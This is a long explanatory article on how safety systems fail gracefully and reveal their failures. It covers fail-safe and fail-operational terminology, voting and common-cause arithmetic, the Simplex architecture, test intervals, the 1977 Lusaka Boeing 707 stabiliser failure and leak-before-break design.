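# Designing safety systems to fail gracefully and to reveal information through their failures

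## What does it mean for a safety system to fail well?

A safety system is equipment or a procedure that responds when something goes wrong to keep the problem from becoming an accident. Examples include a reactor's shutdown circuits and a car's seat belts. Because safety systems can also fail, engineers try to limit the harm a failure causes as well as prevent it. This is often called failing gracefully. They also try to make failures easy to notice, so that someone can repair the system and learn from what went wrong.

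Failing gracefully and revealing information through failure are usually compatible aims, but they can conflict. A system that keeps running smoothly through a breakdown may give its operators no sign that anything has broken. Both aims apply to artificial intelligence (AI) as well as to machinery. In AI, an evaluation is a structured test of what a system can do or how it behaves, and an agent is a system that takes actions through tools, often over many steps.

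### Faults, failures and safe states

A fault is a defect in a part or a design, and a failure occurs when a system stops doing what it should. A weak patch in a tyre wall is a fault. It may cause a failure years later, when the tyre bursts, or it may never cause one.

Computer scientists put a third term, error, between fault and failure. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, define an error as the part of a system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is dormant until it produces an error, and the error becomes a failure only if it reaches the service that users receive, which many errors never do. Rushby (1993), in *Critical System Properties*, describes a computer that passes through a series of internal states and misbehaves only in the last. The fault may have become active much earlier, leaving an error unnoticed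 in every state between. Designers of fault-tolerant systems use that interval to try to detect and correct the error before it affects users.

The *Glossary of terms* (2026) from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation defines a fault as any unplanned departure from the specified mode of operation. This includes much of what other engineers call failure, so a "revealed fault" in nuclear writing is often a "revealed failure" elsewhere. The glossary also counts a component as failed from the moment it becomes incapable of functioning, whether or not anyone needs it then. By that definition, a spare tyre that has gone flat in the boot has already failed, even though the car drives as well as before.

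A safe state is a condition in which the system does acceptably little harm. A stopped train is the usual example. How much harm is acceptable is a judgement about risk, and a safe state can still carry some danger.

### Ways of failing

In a fail-safe design, specified failures lead to a safe state. For example, air pressure holds a train's brakes off, so if the pipe breaks, the pressure drops and the brakes come on.

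A system does not always need to stop when something fails. A fail-soft design keeps the most important functions running at a reduced level after a failure, which engineers also call graceful degradation. For example, the narrow temporary spare tyre in many cars lets the driver get home at low speed.

An aircraft's flight controls have to be fail-operational, meaning that they keep working after a failure, because shutting them down in flight would be dangerous. Designers often combine this with the other approaches in a fixed order. Rushby gives the shorthand "fail-op, fail-op, fail-safe" for a system that must remain fully operational through its first two failures and need only reach a safe state at the third. For example, a control surface on the wing or tail might lock in the neutral position once its control signals no longer yield a clear majority.

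The last pair of terms, fail-closed and fail-open, applies to checks, meaning anything that decides whether an action may go ahead. When a check breaks or is uncertain, a fail-closed design blocks the action and a fail-open design allows it. For example, an electronic door lock cannot check credentials during a power cut. *Fail Safe vs. Fail Secure Electronic Locksets* (2020), a bulletin from the US National Institutes of Health, uses the lock trade's terms, in which a "fail safe" lock opens without power and a "fail secure" lock stays shut. A lock that opens lets rescuers in during a fire, but the term "fail safe" is slightly misleading because an open door is not always safer.

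### Where the definitions disagree

These terms are less settled than they look. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) reviewed how people who write about road vehicles use them. Many publications on automated driving used the terms without defining them, and ISO 26262, the main safety standard for the electronics in cars, did not define them either.

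"Fail-operational" had at least three meanings in the reviewed literature. Some authors meant that the system keeps running after a fault only until it reaches a safe condition, and then stops. Others meant that it continues to provide full service. One publication required only that a fault not lead to a safety-related situation. The difference matters to buyers because a supplier could honestly describe a steering unit as fail-operational even if, after a fault, it works only long enough for the car to reach the hard shoulder.

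"Fail-safe" is also defined inconsistently. Avižienis and colleagues call a system fail-safe if its failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor, meaning that the harm they do is about as great as the benefit the system provides when it works. A system could therefore keep running badly and still qualify. Most of the automotive authors required a fail-safe system to move into a defined state. Stolte and colleagues found one pair of writers, Möller and Hansson, who used "fail-safe" only for systems designed not to fail in the first place and "safe fail" for the ordinary sense.

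There is also a dispute about backups. *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (1991), the work of consultants to the International Atomic Energy Agency, calls a system fail-safe only if its failure leads directly to a safe condition. A system does not qualify if safety depends on a second system starting up. *Fail-safe Systems*, an overview from the engineers' professional body IEEE, similarly distinguishes fail-safe design from simple redundancy, which adds spare components but does not guarantee a safe outcome when one fails.

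Stolte and colleagues propose to clear this up by asking the same few questions of every system. They assign each combination of faults f a value o(f), which is 1 if the system stays in a safe state and still does its specified job, 0 if it is safe but has stopped doing the job, and −1 otherwise. For that combination, the system is fail-unsafe if the value is −1, and fail-safe if the value is 0 and the system has moved to a well-defined condition. If the value is 1, the system is fail-operational when its available performance is at least what is expected of a fault-free system, and "fail-degraded" when it is lower. "Fail-degraded" is their word for what is here called fail-soft, and their example is the limp-home mode in which a car engine finishes the trip at reduced speed.

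One merit of the scheme is that a component and the whole system can get different labels for the same fault. Stolte and colleagues give the example of a car that steers electronically with two motors. When one motor develops a fault, it switches itself into a state in which it applies no force. That motor is fail-safe because it has stopped working without causing harm. The steering as a whole is fail-operational if the second motor alone can supply all the force the car needs, and fail-degraded if it can supply less but still enough to drive safely.

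Their distinction between full and reduced service is stricter than common usage. Many engineers would call an aircraft fail-operational if it could still fly and land with sluggish controls. The looser usage does little harm as long as the speaker says how much of the function remains.

### Safe from what?

Stolte and colleagues apply labels such as "fail-safe" to combinations of faults rather than to whole systems, because a single combination that the designers did not cover would invalidate a label given to the whole system. To call a system fail-safe without qualification, designers would have to know every combination of faults that could occur in it, which Stolte and colleagues call "challenging to say the least". The IAEA had reached much the same view thirty years earlier, holding that "fail-safe" is meaningful only for a stated kind of failure in a stated situation.

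Whether a safety system fails well depends as much on the situation as on the failure itself. ONR's *Safety systems* (2024), a guide for the regulator's inspectors, illustrates this with a seat belt. Its makers design the buckle so that the most likely failures leave it fastened. This protects the passenger in a collision, but if the car then catches fire, a jammed buckle traps them. Stopping a train in a burning tunnel can likewise endanger its passengers.

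Door locks show how designers handle two hazards that require opposite responses. iDigHardware's *Fail Safe vs Fail Secure* (2012), a guide from a website on door hardware, discusses making every electric lock release in a power cut. That would leave buildings open to intruders during every outage. It would also be unsafe on fire doors, where the electric strike (the part of the frame that holds the latch) has to keep the door latched during a fire. NIH likewise requires the doors of biocontainment laboratories to stay locked without power. People inside can still get out, because the requirement concerns the outer side of the door and the rules on exits still apply. Designers can resolve most of this conflict by treating entry and exit as separate functions, each with its own safe state. The conflict in seat belt design can't be separated as neatly.

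Nobody can make every failure safe, even for one named hazard. ONR considers this very difficult and asks designers to concentrate on the most likely failures and on the loss of supplies such as electricity. It is also sceptical of some operators' rule of thumb that a system is fail-safe if at least 90 per cent of its failures are safe. A system can easily pass that test and still be too likely to fail when it is needed.

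### Revealed and hidden failures

A revealed failure is apparent when it happens, while an unrevealed failure stays hidden until a test or an emergency exposes it. For example, a driver facing a garage wall can see that a headlamp bulb has blown, but a dead smoke alarm gives no sign that it has failed. The mechanism that reveals failures can also go wrong. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish between a false alarm when the system is fine and silence when it has failed.

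Events also reveal failures. An incident is an unwanted safety event, and a near miss is one that could have caused serious harm but did not. A precursor is an event that completes part of the sequence leading to an accident. Suppose a driver has a puncture on a quiet street and discovers that the spare is flat. Nobody is hurt, but on a dark motorway the same two failures could have left the car stranded in traffic. This event is a precursor, and it reveals a problem with the spare that a year of uneventful driving would not have.

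Official definitions of these terms differ. ONR includes near misses among incidents. IAEA's current glossary defines an accident precursor as an initiating event that could lead to accident conditions. This is narrower than the everyday sense because it excludes faults that don't initiate anything, such as a flat spare tire. The agency also acknowledges that, in the past, some events were accidents under its safety standards but only incidents on its public scale for rating nuclear events. Comparing incident counts across industries therefore requires checking the definitions first.

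### Two separate aims

A safety system's failure can be harmful or harmless, and either way it can be evident or hidden, which makes four kinds of failure. ONR uses this classification, and the examples below are adapted from its guide. "Harmful" here means that the failure removes some or all of the protection, even if no accident has followed yet.

| | Revealed | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless** | The wire from a sensor breaks. The current falls below the lowest valid reading, which exposes the break and shuts the plant down. | A switch for suspending protection during maintenance breaks. Protection stays on, and nobody knows until someone tries the switch. |
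| **Harmful** | The wire from a sensor breaks. The operators learn of it, but no shutdown follows. | A circuit signals good health by pulsing and triggers a shutdown by going quiet. It starts to pulse by itself, so it looks healthy and can no longer trigger anything. |

Making a failure safe and making it noticeable take different work. An alarm on the broken wire alerts the operators but does not shut the plant down. A second sensor maintains protection when the first one fails, but may well make that failure harder to notice because the readings continue. Some designs do both, as in the top left cell of the table. The 2026 draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* calls for both in buildings too, saying that failure modes should be "gradual and detectable", with enough time for a remedy.

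If designers cannot make a failure both safe and self-revealing, ONR prefers that they make it safe. If they cannot do that, they should make it reveal itself at once or as soon as possible afterwards. Failures in the bottom right cell worry the regulator most, and a single one may disqualify a design from being called fail-safe. Even failures in the top left cell cause problems when they are frequent. Repeated harmless shutdowns mean repeated restarts, which are a more dangerous phase of operation, and they put pressure on staff to get the plant running before anyone has fully resolved the fault. They also make people less likely to believe that a shutdown signals real trouble.

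Failures in the top right cell are easy to underrate. ONR considers a system likely to be acceptable from a safety point of view if all its failures fall in the top row, and that seems right for a broken maintenance switch. But a failure can change rows depending on where one draws the system's boundary. The flat tyre in the boot has lost its whole function as a spare, so as a spare it belongs at the bottom right. The car still drives perfectly, so a driver who thinks only about the car will call the failure harmless, even though the car has lost its margin for another puncture. Rushby notes that an error that poses little immediate danger can leave a system much more susceptible to failure when a second fault arrives.

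In his "fail-op, fail-op, fail-safe" sequence, the system could absorb the first two failures without any sign to the crew. The crew would then believe that they could lose two more components and keep full control, when in fact they would lose it at the next failure, which would be the third.

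## How do engineers make a failure lead to a safe state?

### Removing power to reach safety

Engineers can make a failure safe by letting a machine run only while it has power, so that losing power stops it. They call this de-energise-to-safe design. The modern railway air brake works this way, but George Westinghouse's first version needed air pressure to apply the brakes, so losing pressure disabled them.

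George Westinghouse's brake of 1869 sent compressed air down a pipe from the locomotive to press the brakes on. If the train broke in two and the hoses between carriages tore apart, the air escaped and the brake was useless, according to Railway Wonders of the World. In the early 1870s Westinghouse reversed the system. According to ASME, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, he gave each vehicle its own air reservoir and a control valve, and kept the whole pipe under pressure. When the pressure falls, the valve applies the brakes with air from the reservoir. The driver lets air out of the pipe to slow the train, and a break in the pipe has the same effect.

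In a train with air brakes, each carriage stores the energy it needs to stop in its own reservoir, so the train can still brake if the pipe breaks. This design does not protect against an empty reservoir. If a train stands for long enough, its reservoirs can leak until the brakes release, so crews also set hand brakes.

Many nuclear reactors use the same principle. Electromagnets hold up the control rods, which absorb neutrons, and if the current fails, the rods drop into the core and stop the chain reaction. *Basic Design for Safety Principles* (Leveson, 2006), a set of MIT lecture notes, describes a bathyscaphe, a deep-diving vessel, whose ballast is held by magnets, so a power cut releases the ballast and the vessel rises. In both cases, the protection works even if nobody notices the failure. However, the reactor is only partly safe, because its fuel keeps producing heat after the chain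 reaction stops, and the pumps that cool it may need the power that has just failed.

### Passive and active safeguards

Leveson classes devices like these as passive safeguards, which keep a system safe by their presence and fail into a safe state. An active safeguard has to detect a hazard and then correct it. A gas detector that closes a valve is active because the sensor, the logic and the valve must all work when gas leaks.

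Passive safeguards rely on physical principles, which are more dependable than detection and recovery. But they also restrict the designer more, and sometimes none is feasible. The early Apollo missions flew a path that would carry the spacecraft back to Earth if its engine failed on reaching the Moon. This protected the crew without any equipment, but it limited the planners to such paths.

Passive and active safeguards differ in degree. Leveson lists the air brake as passive, yet its control valve has to move when the pressure falls, and a valve can stick. Where a design depends heavily on detection, she calls for extremely reliable detectors. Engineers can add equipment to test the detector and more equipment to supervise the tests, but each addition makes the system more complicated and so less likely to work when needed.

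### Watchdog timers

A computer can fail without losing power. If its program freezes, the outputs may stay at their last values, so a running motor keeps running. Engineers guard against this with a watchdog timer, a countdown that the program restarts at regular intervals. If the program freezes, the countdown runs out and triggers a protective action, such as a reset or a shutdown.

A reset is often enough. Rushby notes that a cosmic ray or electrical disturbance can briefly corrupt a processor without damaging the hardware, and that such temporary faults are many times more common than permanent ones. arc42, a guide to software quality, groups the watchdog with the dead man's switch, which stops a machine when its operator lets go of a handle.

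Both devices detect silence and nothing else. A program that calculates the wrong speed on schedule will keep restarting its watchdog.

Engineers also need to design the protective action carefully. Leveson describes three ways to stop a machine. An emergency stop cuts power to every circuit. A second kind stops the machine at once but leaves some circuits live because cutting them would cause damage, and a third lets the machine finish its current task. arc42 warns of transitions that stop halfway, so that one part halts while another keeps moving. For example, a chemical reactor that loses its cooling pump but keeps receiving raw material is in more danger than before the stop. arc42 therefore recommends interrupting the shutdown during tests, for instance by cutting the power partway through.

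### Voting and common causes

When one sensor is not reliable enough, designers install several and combine their signals by voting. A channel is a sensor together with the wiring and logic that carry its reading. In a two-out-of-three vote, the plant shuts down if at least two of the three channels signal for a shutdown.

Suppose each channel has a probability p of failing to respond to a real emergency, and that the channels fail independently. The vote fails if two or three channels fail. There are three possible pairs, and each has a probability of p²(1 − p) of failing while the remaining channel works. The probability that all three fail is p³. Adding these gives:

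3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

If p is 0.01, the vote would miss about 1 emergency in 3,400 (0.0003 − 0.000002 = 0.000298). A single channel would miss 1 in 100, about 34 times as many.

That improvement depends on the safeguards being independent. In a common-cause failure, one cause disables several safeguards that were meant to be independent. *Graceful Degradation in Functional Safety* (Houtermans, 2026), a guide from a safety-training company, gives the examples of channels that share a cabinet, a power supply or a configuration error.

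Now suppose that 1 in 10 channel failures comes from a cause that disables all three channels together. Each channel still fails with probability 0.01, but 0.001 of that is the common cause and about 0.009 is independent. The vote fails if the common cause strikes, or if it does not strike and at least two channels fail by themselves:

0.001 + 0.999 × (3 × 0.009² − 2 × 0.009³) ≈ 0.001 + 0.00024 = 0.00124

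The vote is now about four times as likely to fail as the first calculation suggested, and the common cause accounts for four-fifths of the total. Better sensors that made independent failures ten times rarer would lower the probability of failure only to about 0.0010, and adding channels that share the same weakness could not bring it below 0.001. To lower it further, engineers need to reduce what the channels share, for instance by giving each its own power supply or using different designs.

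How a channel fails also matters. Rushby compares two ways of organising four channels. One can withstand any single failure, including a channel that sends different values to different listeners. The other can withstand three channels going silent, but fails if a single channel sends misleading values. Redundancy can also create false confidence, and Leveson cites the space shuttle Challenger as an example.

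Software is the hardest case because identical copies of a program contain the same design faults, and a single input can trigger them in every copy. *GURU* (2026), a paper on supervising AI agents in engineering work, cites experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, where such faults are the main concern about common-cause failure. The established defence there is diversity, which means using different designs for the same job.

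Leveson is sceptical of how much diversity can achieve in software. Separately written versions of a program turned out to share many faults, and she finds neither data nor theory to support claims that voting among them gives extremely high reliability. Rushby considers assuming independence reasonable for physical faults in hardware but questionable for design faults in software. Diversity may still be worth having because it can remove some shared faults, but it does not justify multiplying failure probabilities as if the remaining faults were independent.

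### Needless shutdowns

In a fail-safe design, many failures shut the plant down, sometimes when nothing is wrong with the plant itself. The regulator ONR objects to frequent unnecessary shutdowns because restarting is dangerous and staff stop believing the alarm. These objections apply to any fail-safe design. Voting lets designers choose how many of these shutdowns to accept.

In a one-out-of-two arrangement, either channel can shut the plant down. An emergency is missed only if both channels fail, but a false alarm from either one causes a stop. A two-out-of-two arrangement requires both channels to agree, so a single failed channel can block a needed shutdown, but a false stop requires false alarms from both. The table assumes that each channel has a 0.01 probability of missing an emergency and the same probability of raising a false alarm. The middle column includes the common cause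 from the calculation above, while false alarms are treated as independent.

| Arrangement | Misses an emergency, independent channels | Misses an emergency, with common cause | Shuts down needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| One-out-of-two | 0.0001 | 0.00108 | 0.0199 |
| Two-out-of-two | 0.0199 | 0.0189 | 0.0001 |
| Two-out-of-three | 0.000298 | 0.00124 | 0.000298 |

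Two-out-of-three voting misses about three times as many emergencies as one-out-of-two if the channels fail independently, but only about 15 per cent more if common-cause failures are included, because those failures defeat both arrangements equally. A plant that adds a third channel and requires two to agree therefore gives up little protection and avoids nearly all needless stops.

Needless stops can also reduce protection indirectly. arc42 warns that operators who have experienced many of them may override the safety logic altogether. If staff at a plant with one-out-of-two protection get so tired of false alarms that they leave the protection switched off 1 per cent of the time, the probability of missing an emergency rises from 0.0001 to about 0.01, which is no better than a single channel that stays switched on. Leveson advises making it quick and easy to return to normal operation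 after a stop, so that people have less reason to bypass the protection.

### Planned degraded modes

A plant can keep running after a sensor fails if its designers have planned how to run without it. Houtermans gives the example of a large rotating machine with three speed sensors and a two-out-of-three vote. When one sensor persistently disagrees with the other two, the logic isolates it and raises an alarm. The machine then runs on the remaining pair for up to 24 hours, which earlier calculations have shown to be acceptable. If another sensor fails or the time runs out, the machine shuts down.

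The time limit keeps the extra risk small. Without one, Houtermans writes, "you are simply running a broken system." IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, sets no fixed limit, so designers have to justify their own based on failure rates and how quickly their staff can make repairs.

They also have to decide how the remaining pair votes. If the logic counts the isolated sensor as a vote for shutdown, one more vote is enough and the pair works as one-out-of-two. If it ignores the isolated sensor but still requires two votes, the pair works as two-out-of-two. Houtermans describes his degraded mode as one-out-of-two, but his sample program shuts the machine down only when both remaining sensors read above the limit. For the independent channels in the table, the program's rule is about 200 times as likely to miss an emergency as the one he describes.

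A test that isolated one sensor and then simulated excessive speed on just one of the others would expose a mismatch like this. Houtermans recommends deliberately injecting faults during tests and complains that acceptance tests barely cover degraded modes.

Simpler fallbacks can be just as effective. Leveson gives the example of traffic lights that fail to flashing red or yellow, which leaves drivers to manage the junction with care. She asks designers to specify when a system should enter each fallback state and how it should leave it. A machine that resumes exactly where it stopped may no longer be in a safe position, so designers also need to plan the restart.

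### A simple controller behind a complex one

Voting among complex programs can fail when the programs share faults. In a 2001 paper, Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described an alternative called the Simplex architecture. It pairs a complex controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple one that engineers have verified, and a monitor switches control between them. Foo's slides on the paper, also titled *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, summarise the reasoning that reliability depends less on how diverse the components are than on having a simple, dependable core for the critical functions.

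*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a system that has two programs for sorting a list. The fast one is too complicated to verify, but the slow one has been proven correct. The system lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, change or delete any. A checker then tests whether the list is in order. If the result is wrong or arrives late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct, whatever faults the fast program has.

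A sorted list is easy to check, but it may be impossible to tell whether a steering command is the right one. For machines, Sha therefore uses a weaker test. The monitor predicts the state the command would lead to and rejects the command if the system might become unstable there. Otherwise it lets the command through, even if it may not be the best. In his practical example, the Boeing 777, the normal flight software was new and sophisticated, and the backup used control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions the backup can handle.

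For this to work, the complex software must be unable to corrupt the simple controller, and the simple controller must always run on time.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, used a simple controller to back up a neural network that balances a pole upright on a rotating arm. They estimated the region of states from which the simple controller could still recover. If x lists how far the angles and speeds of the pole and arm are from perfect balance, the region contains every state for which xᵀPx is less than 1, where P is a fixed table of numbers computed in advance. The value of xᵀPx is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the region. When the value reaches 1, the simple controller takes over, and it keeps control until the value falls below 0.1 so that the two controllers do not switch back and forth.

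When Nesti and colleagues gave the pole a strong push, the network drove it towards instability and the simple controller brought it back. The design's one gap was that a bad command could carry the pole past the point of recovery in a single step, before the monitor reacted. Checking the predicted next state would close this gap, but they left the check out because computing time was short and their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious. The pole never got past recovery this way in their experiments, but that does not guarantee it never will.

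Their second machine, a small rover, combines a degraded mode with a stop. Its top speed is about 3 metres per second. As the rover gets closer to an obstacle, the safe controller limits its speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and then stops it until a person acknowledges the stop.

The drawback of Simplex is that the monitor may intervene unnecessarily. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues point out in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) that how freely the complex controller can operate depends on how precisely the designers have identified the region from which the backup can recover. If they know this region only roughly, they have to leave a wide safety margin, so the backup takes over early and often.

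Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, measured this drawback in a driving simulator. They made a learned driving system ignore an obstacle and ran each setting ten times. With the obstacle in the car's own lane, the unguarded car hit it every time. Adding a guard that used a simple laser-based detector and could stop the car prevented every collision. With the obstacle in the next lane, where it posed no danger, the unguarded car always finished its route, but the guarded car finished only once because it kept braking unnecessarily.

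Bansal and colleagues then let the guard use the learned system's estimate of where the lanes were, and the car finished seven of ten runs. Safety standards normally forbid a guard from relying on unverified information. They prove that doing so is acceptable under certain conditions, including that lane detection and obstacle detection do not depend on each other's results.

That condition is weaker than it may sound, because the two functions use the same sensor data. A single sensor fault could upset both, and the experiment assumes that sensors never fail. If both functions went wrong together, the improved guard might not brake for an obstacle when the plainer guard would have. Bansal and colleagues answer that neither design guarantees safety when the lane estimate is wrong. This is true of the formal guarantee, but a buyer would also want to know how often the plainer guard prevents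 crashes that the guarantee does not cover.

### When no single state is safe

All these methods need a safe state to move to, but an aircraft in flight cannot reach one by stopping. Leveson notes that some aircraft are too unstable for a pilot to fly by hand, so they carry an analogue backup that does less than the main computer but keeps them controllable.

Designers can also choose which part breaks first. If a jet engine loses several fan blades, the imbalance could destroy the wing. Designers therefore make the engine's mounting give way before the wing does, so the engine falls off. Losing an engine is serious, but the aircraft can survive it.

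Security can require the opposite of what safety requires. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder proposed the principle of fail-safe defaults for computers. As arc42 explains, this principle bases access on permission rather than exclusion, so the system is fail-closed and refuses everyone it has no explicit grounds to admit. This rule tends to expose mistakes, because someone wrongly left off the list of permitted users will complain. If the system relied on a list of banned users instead, a person left off by mistake could get in unnoticed.

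The same rule would lock people in during a fire if it were applied to a building without further thought. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* illustrates fail-safe defaults with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot open and insiders may use only in an emergency. A thief can still leave that way, but an alarm alerts the shop. A cockpit door is harder to design because a hijacker and a crew member trying to reach a collapsed pilot would both need to get in, and a lock that keeps out the hijacker can also keep out the crew member.

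The air brake engages when it loses its signal, which is sensible because stopping a train is usually harmless. If the action itself is dangerous, losing the signal should not trigger it. Leveson writes that safety in a nuclear weapon depends on the device not working. Designers require a special signal of human intent, complex enough that a fire or a stray current is very unlikely to produce it. She also warns against treating the absence of an "armed" signal as proof that a system is unarmed, since a broken wire would also remove the signal.

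Rockets fall between these cases. Blowing up a rocket that has gone off course protects people on the ground, but Leveson notes that destruct equipment can itself do harm if it goes off by accident. If the charge fires whenever the rocket loses contact with the ground, a broken receiver would destroy a healthy rocket. If it fires only on command, a stray rocket with a broken receiver would keep flying. With a second receiver, engineers must again choose between one-out-of-two and two-out-of-two voting, and the right choice can change during a flight, depending on what lies below and whether anyone is on board.

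## How can a system be built so that its failures show themselves?

The voting calculations gave each channel a 0.01 probability of missing an emergency. That figure depends on how often a channel breaks and how long it stays broken before anyone finds out. A channel that fails once in fifty years but stays broken for ten years protects less than one that fails every year and is repaired the next day.

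### Four classes of failure

IEC 61508, the standard for electronic safety systems, uses much the same grid as ONR, but calls failures "safe" or "dangerous" instead of harmless or harmful, and "detected" or "undetected" instead of revealed or hidden. Schneider Electric's *Functional Safety Terminology* reproduces the standard's definition of a safe failure as one that triggers the protection needlessly or makes this more likely. A failure is "detected" if the system's automatic self-checks, called diagnostics, catch it.

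| | Detected | Undetected |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | A sensor's reading jumps to an impossibly high value, which would cause a shutdown. A self-check flags the sensor. | A sensor slowly drifts high. The plant will shut down too early, and nobody knows yet. |
| **Dangerous** | A sensor's reading freezes at a normal value. Comparison with a second sensor exposes it. | A shut-off valve sticks open. Nothing tries to close it until a test or an emergency. |

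Engineers using the standard also give each class a rate, written λ and measured in failures per hour. The rate of dangerous detected failures is λ_DD, that of dangerous undetected failures is λ_DU, and λ_S covers both kinds of safe failure. Two ratios summarise them:

Diagnostic coverage = λ_DD / (λ_DD + λ_DU)

Safe failure fraction = (λ_S + λ_DD) / (λ_S + λ_DD + λ_DU)

Suppose that of every 100 failures in a type of sensor, 50 are safe, 45 are dangerous but detected, and 5 are dangerous and undetected. The diagnostic coverage is 90 per cent, because 45 of the 50 dangerous failures are detected. *Safe vs Dangerous*, a post by the chip maker Analog Devices, counts both safe failures and detected dangerous ones in the safe failure fraction, which makes it 95 per cent. Schneider Electric's glossary counts only safe failures, which makes it 50 per cent. A buyer comparing two suppliers needs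 to know which formula each one used.

The safe failure fraction can improve without any gain in protection. If the maker adds a part that causes another 100 safe failures, the fraction rises to 97.5 per cent, but the 5 dangerous hidden failures remain and needless shutdowns increase. Analog Devices' *I Think I Might Be Losing My Faith in SFF* describes a similar loophole. A memory block with 1,000 failures per billion hours might reach a fraction of about 99.9 per cent through error correction, leaving 1 dangerous hidden failure per billion hours. The designer could then add an unchecked circuit with 9 such failures and still claim 99 per cent for the whole. The post calls this bad practice, though it complies with the standard. For the people relying on the protection, the rate of dangerous hidden failures, λ_DU, matters more than either ratio.

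### The time between tests

A dangerous undetected failure lasts until the next full test, so the test interval determines how much harm it can do. Take a safeguard with one channel that works perfectly just after a test, with the next test due T hours later. The probability that it has failed unnoticed by time t is 1 − e^(−λ_DU t), which is very close to λ_DU × t when that product is small. This probability climbs in a straight line from 0 to λ_DU × T, so its average over the interval is half the final value:

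(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ λ_DU t dt = λ_DU × T / 2

In other words, a hidden failure is equally likely to begin at any time between tests, so on average it lasts half the interval.

Suppose the channel suffers 2 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures an hour, about one in 57 years, and has no diagnostics. With yearly tests (T = 8,760 hours), the average probability that it will fail to work in an emergency is 2 × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2, or about 0.0088. If diagnostics catch 90 per cent of these failures immediately, the rate of undetected dangerous failures, λ_DU, falls to 2 × 10⁻⁷ and the probability to about 0.00088. Testing every five weeks without diagnostics would give about the same probability. SINTEF's *PDS Method Handbook* (2010), a Norwegian guide to such calculations, recognises that real emergencies can also serve as tests.

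The formula assumes that the failure rate is constant, that emergencies arrive independently of the test schedule, and that tests and repairs take negligible time. It also assumes that whenever the diagnostics report a failure, the plant stops or the staff repair the channel immediately. If the plant instead ran unprotected for three days (72 hours) during each repair, that would add 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ × 72, or about 0.00013, to the 0.00088.

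A bigger assumption is that every test finds every hidden failure. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Glossary* calls this "as good as new", because the calculation returns the probability of failure to its starting value after each test. Real tests often miss some failures. For example, staff may check that a valve receives the signal to close but not close it all the way. If the yearly test finds only 90 per cent of hidden failures and the rest wait for an overhaul every ten years, the average probability of failure for the channel without diagnostics nearly doubles, from 0.0088 to about 0.017 (0.9 × 0.0088 + 0.1 × 0.088).

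### The accident at Lusaka

A constant failure rate poorly describes metal fatigue, in which repeated loads make a crack grow until the part breaks. On 14 May 1977, a Dan-Air Boeing 707 freighter was approaching Lusaka in good weather when the right half of its horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, came off. The aircraft dived into the ground from about 800 feet, killing all six people on board. Wilkinson (1979), in *Aircraft Accident Report No. 9/78*, traced the accident to a structure that Boeing had designed to be fail-safe.

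The main beam at the rear of the stabiliser contained three lengthwise strips of metal called chords. The middle chord was meant to take over if the top one broke, and it carried almost no load in normal flight, which protected it from fatigue. A crack started at a fastener hole in the top chord and grew for about 7,200 flights until the chord broke. The rest of the beam then lasted probably no more than 100 flights.

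Boeing had calculated that the middle chord would be strong enough. But the stub of the top chord was so stiff that some of the load flowed back up into it, pulling the middle chord apart in a direction where it was weak. Boeing had tested the backup structure on the earlier 707-100, whose beam had two chords, but relied on analysis for the redesigned stabiliser, as the rules allowed.

Boeing's recommended inspection plan, an external visual check every 1,800 hours, depended on the same calculation. Wilkinson found that a partial crack was practically invisible in such a check, while a broken chord would probably have been noticeable. The plan could therefore work only if the damaged beam survived until the next check. This aircraft averaged just under four hours a flight, so 1,800 hours was about 480 flights. At most 100 flights passed between the chord breaking and the stabiliser coming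 off, so a check would have fallen in that gap only about one time in five. The last check before the accident was 176 flights earlier, when the chord had probably not yet broken through.

Wilkinson concluded that a structure with a single backup is fail-safe only until its main part breaks. After that, someone has to find the break before the backup weakens too, so the design has to include inspection. Inspectors then found cracks in the same beam on 38 of the 521 aircraft flying with this type of stabiliser.

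Inspection methods also had to improve. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, ordered visual inspections four days after the crash, according to its account *Boeing 707-300*. Nine days later it required dye or electrical methods, and in July it required a better electrical method. It later ordered repeat inspections every 375 flights and, in 1979, a fourth chord.

In December 1978 the FAA began requiring damage tolerance in new designs. Under this approach, designers assume that the structure will crack. They work out how fast a crack would grow and how much damage the structure can bear, then schedule inspections to find the crack in time. The FAA writes that many consider the Lusaka crash the final catalyst, although the industry was already discussing the change.

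Damage tolerance still depends on knowing the loads. After the accident, test flights showed that opening the speed brakes on landing shook the stabiliser about five times a second, with peaks at 80 per cent of the highest load in a typical flight. These loads, which Boeing's original fatigue analysis had left out, explained why the crack had grown faster than expected. An inspection schedule based on that analysis would have allowed too much time between checks.

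### Leaks and deliberate crashes

In some designs the damage produces an obvious sign, so people depend less on scheduled inspections. Engineers who design pressure vessels and pipes aim for leak-before-break, in which a crack grows right through the wall and lets fluid escape before it is long enough to burst the vessel. A simplified formula for the critical size of a crack is:

a_c = (1/π) × (K/σ)²

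Here a_c is half the crack's length when it suddenly starts to run, K is the material's toughness and σ is the stress pulling the crack open. A crack that starts at the surface and spreads evenly is about twice as long as it is deep, so when it breaks through a wall of thickness t, half its length is about t. The vessel should leak before the crack runs if t is well below a_c.

For a steel with a toughness of 100 MPa√m under a stress of 150 MPa, the critical crack size a_c is about 14 centimetres, so a wall 2 centimetres thick would leak long before it burst. For a brittle steel with a toughness of 30 MPa√m under the same stress, a_c is only 1.3 centimetres, and the same wall could burst without leaking first.

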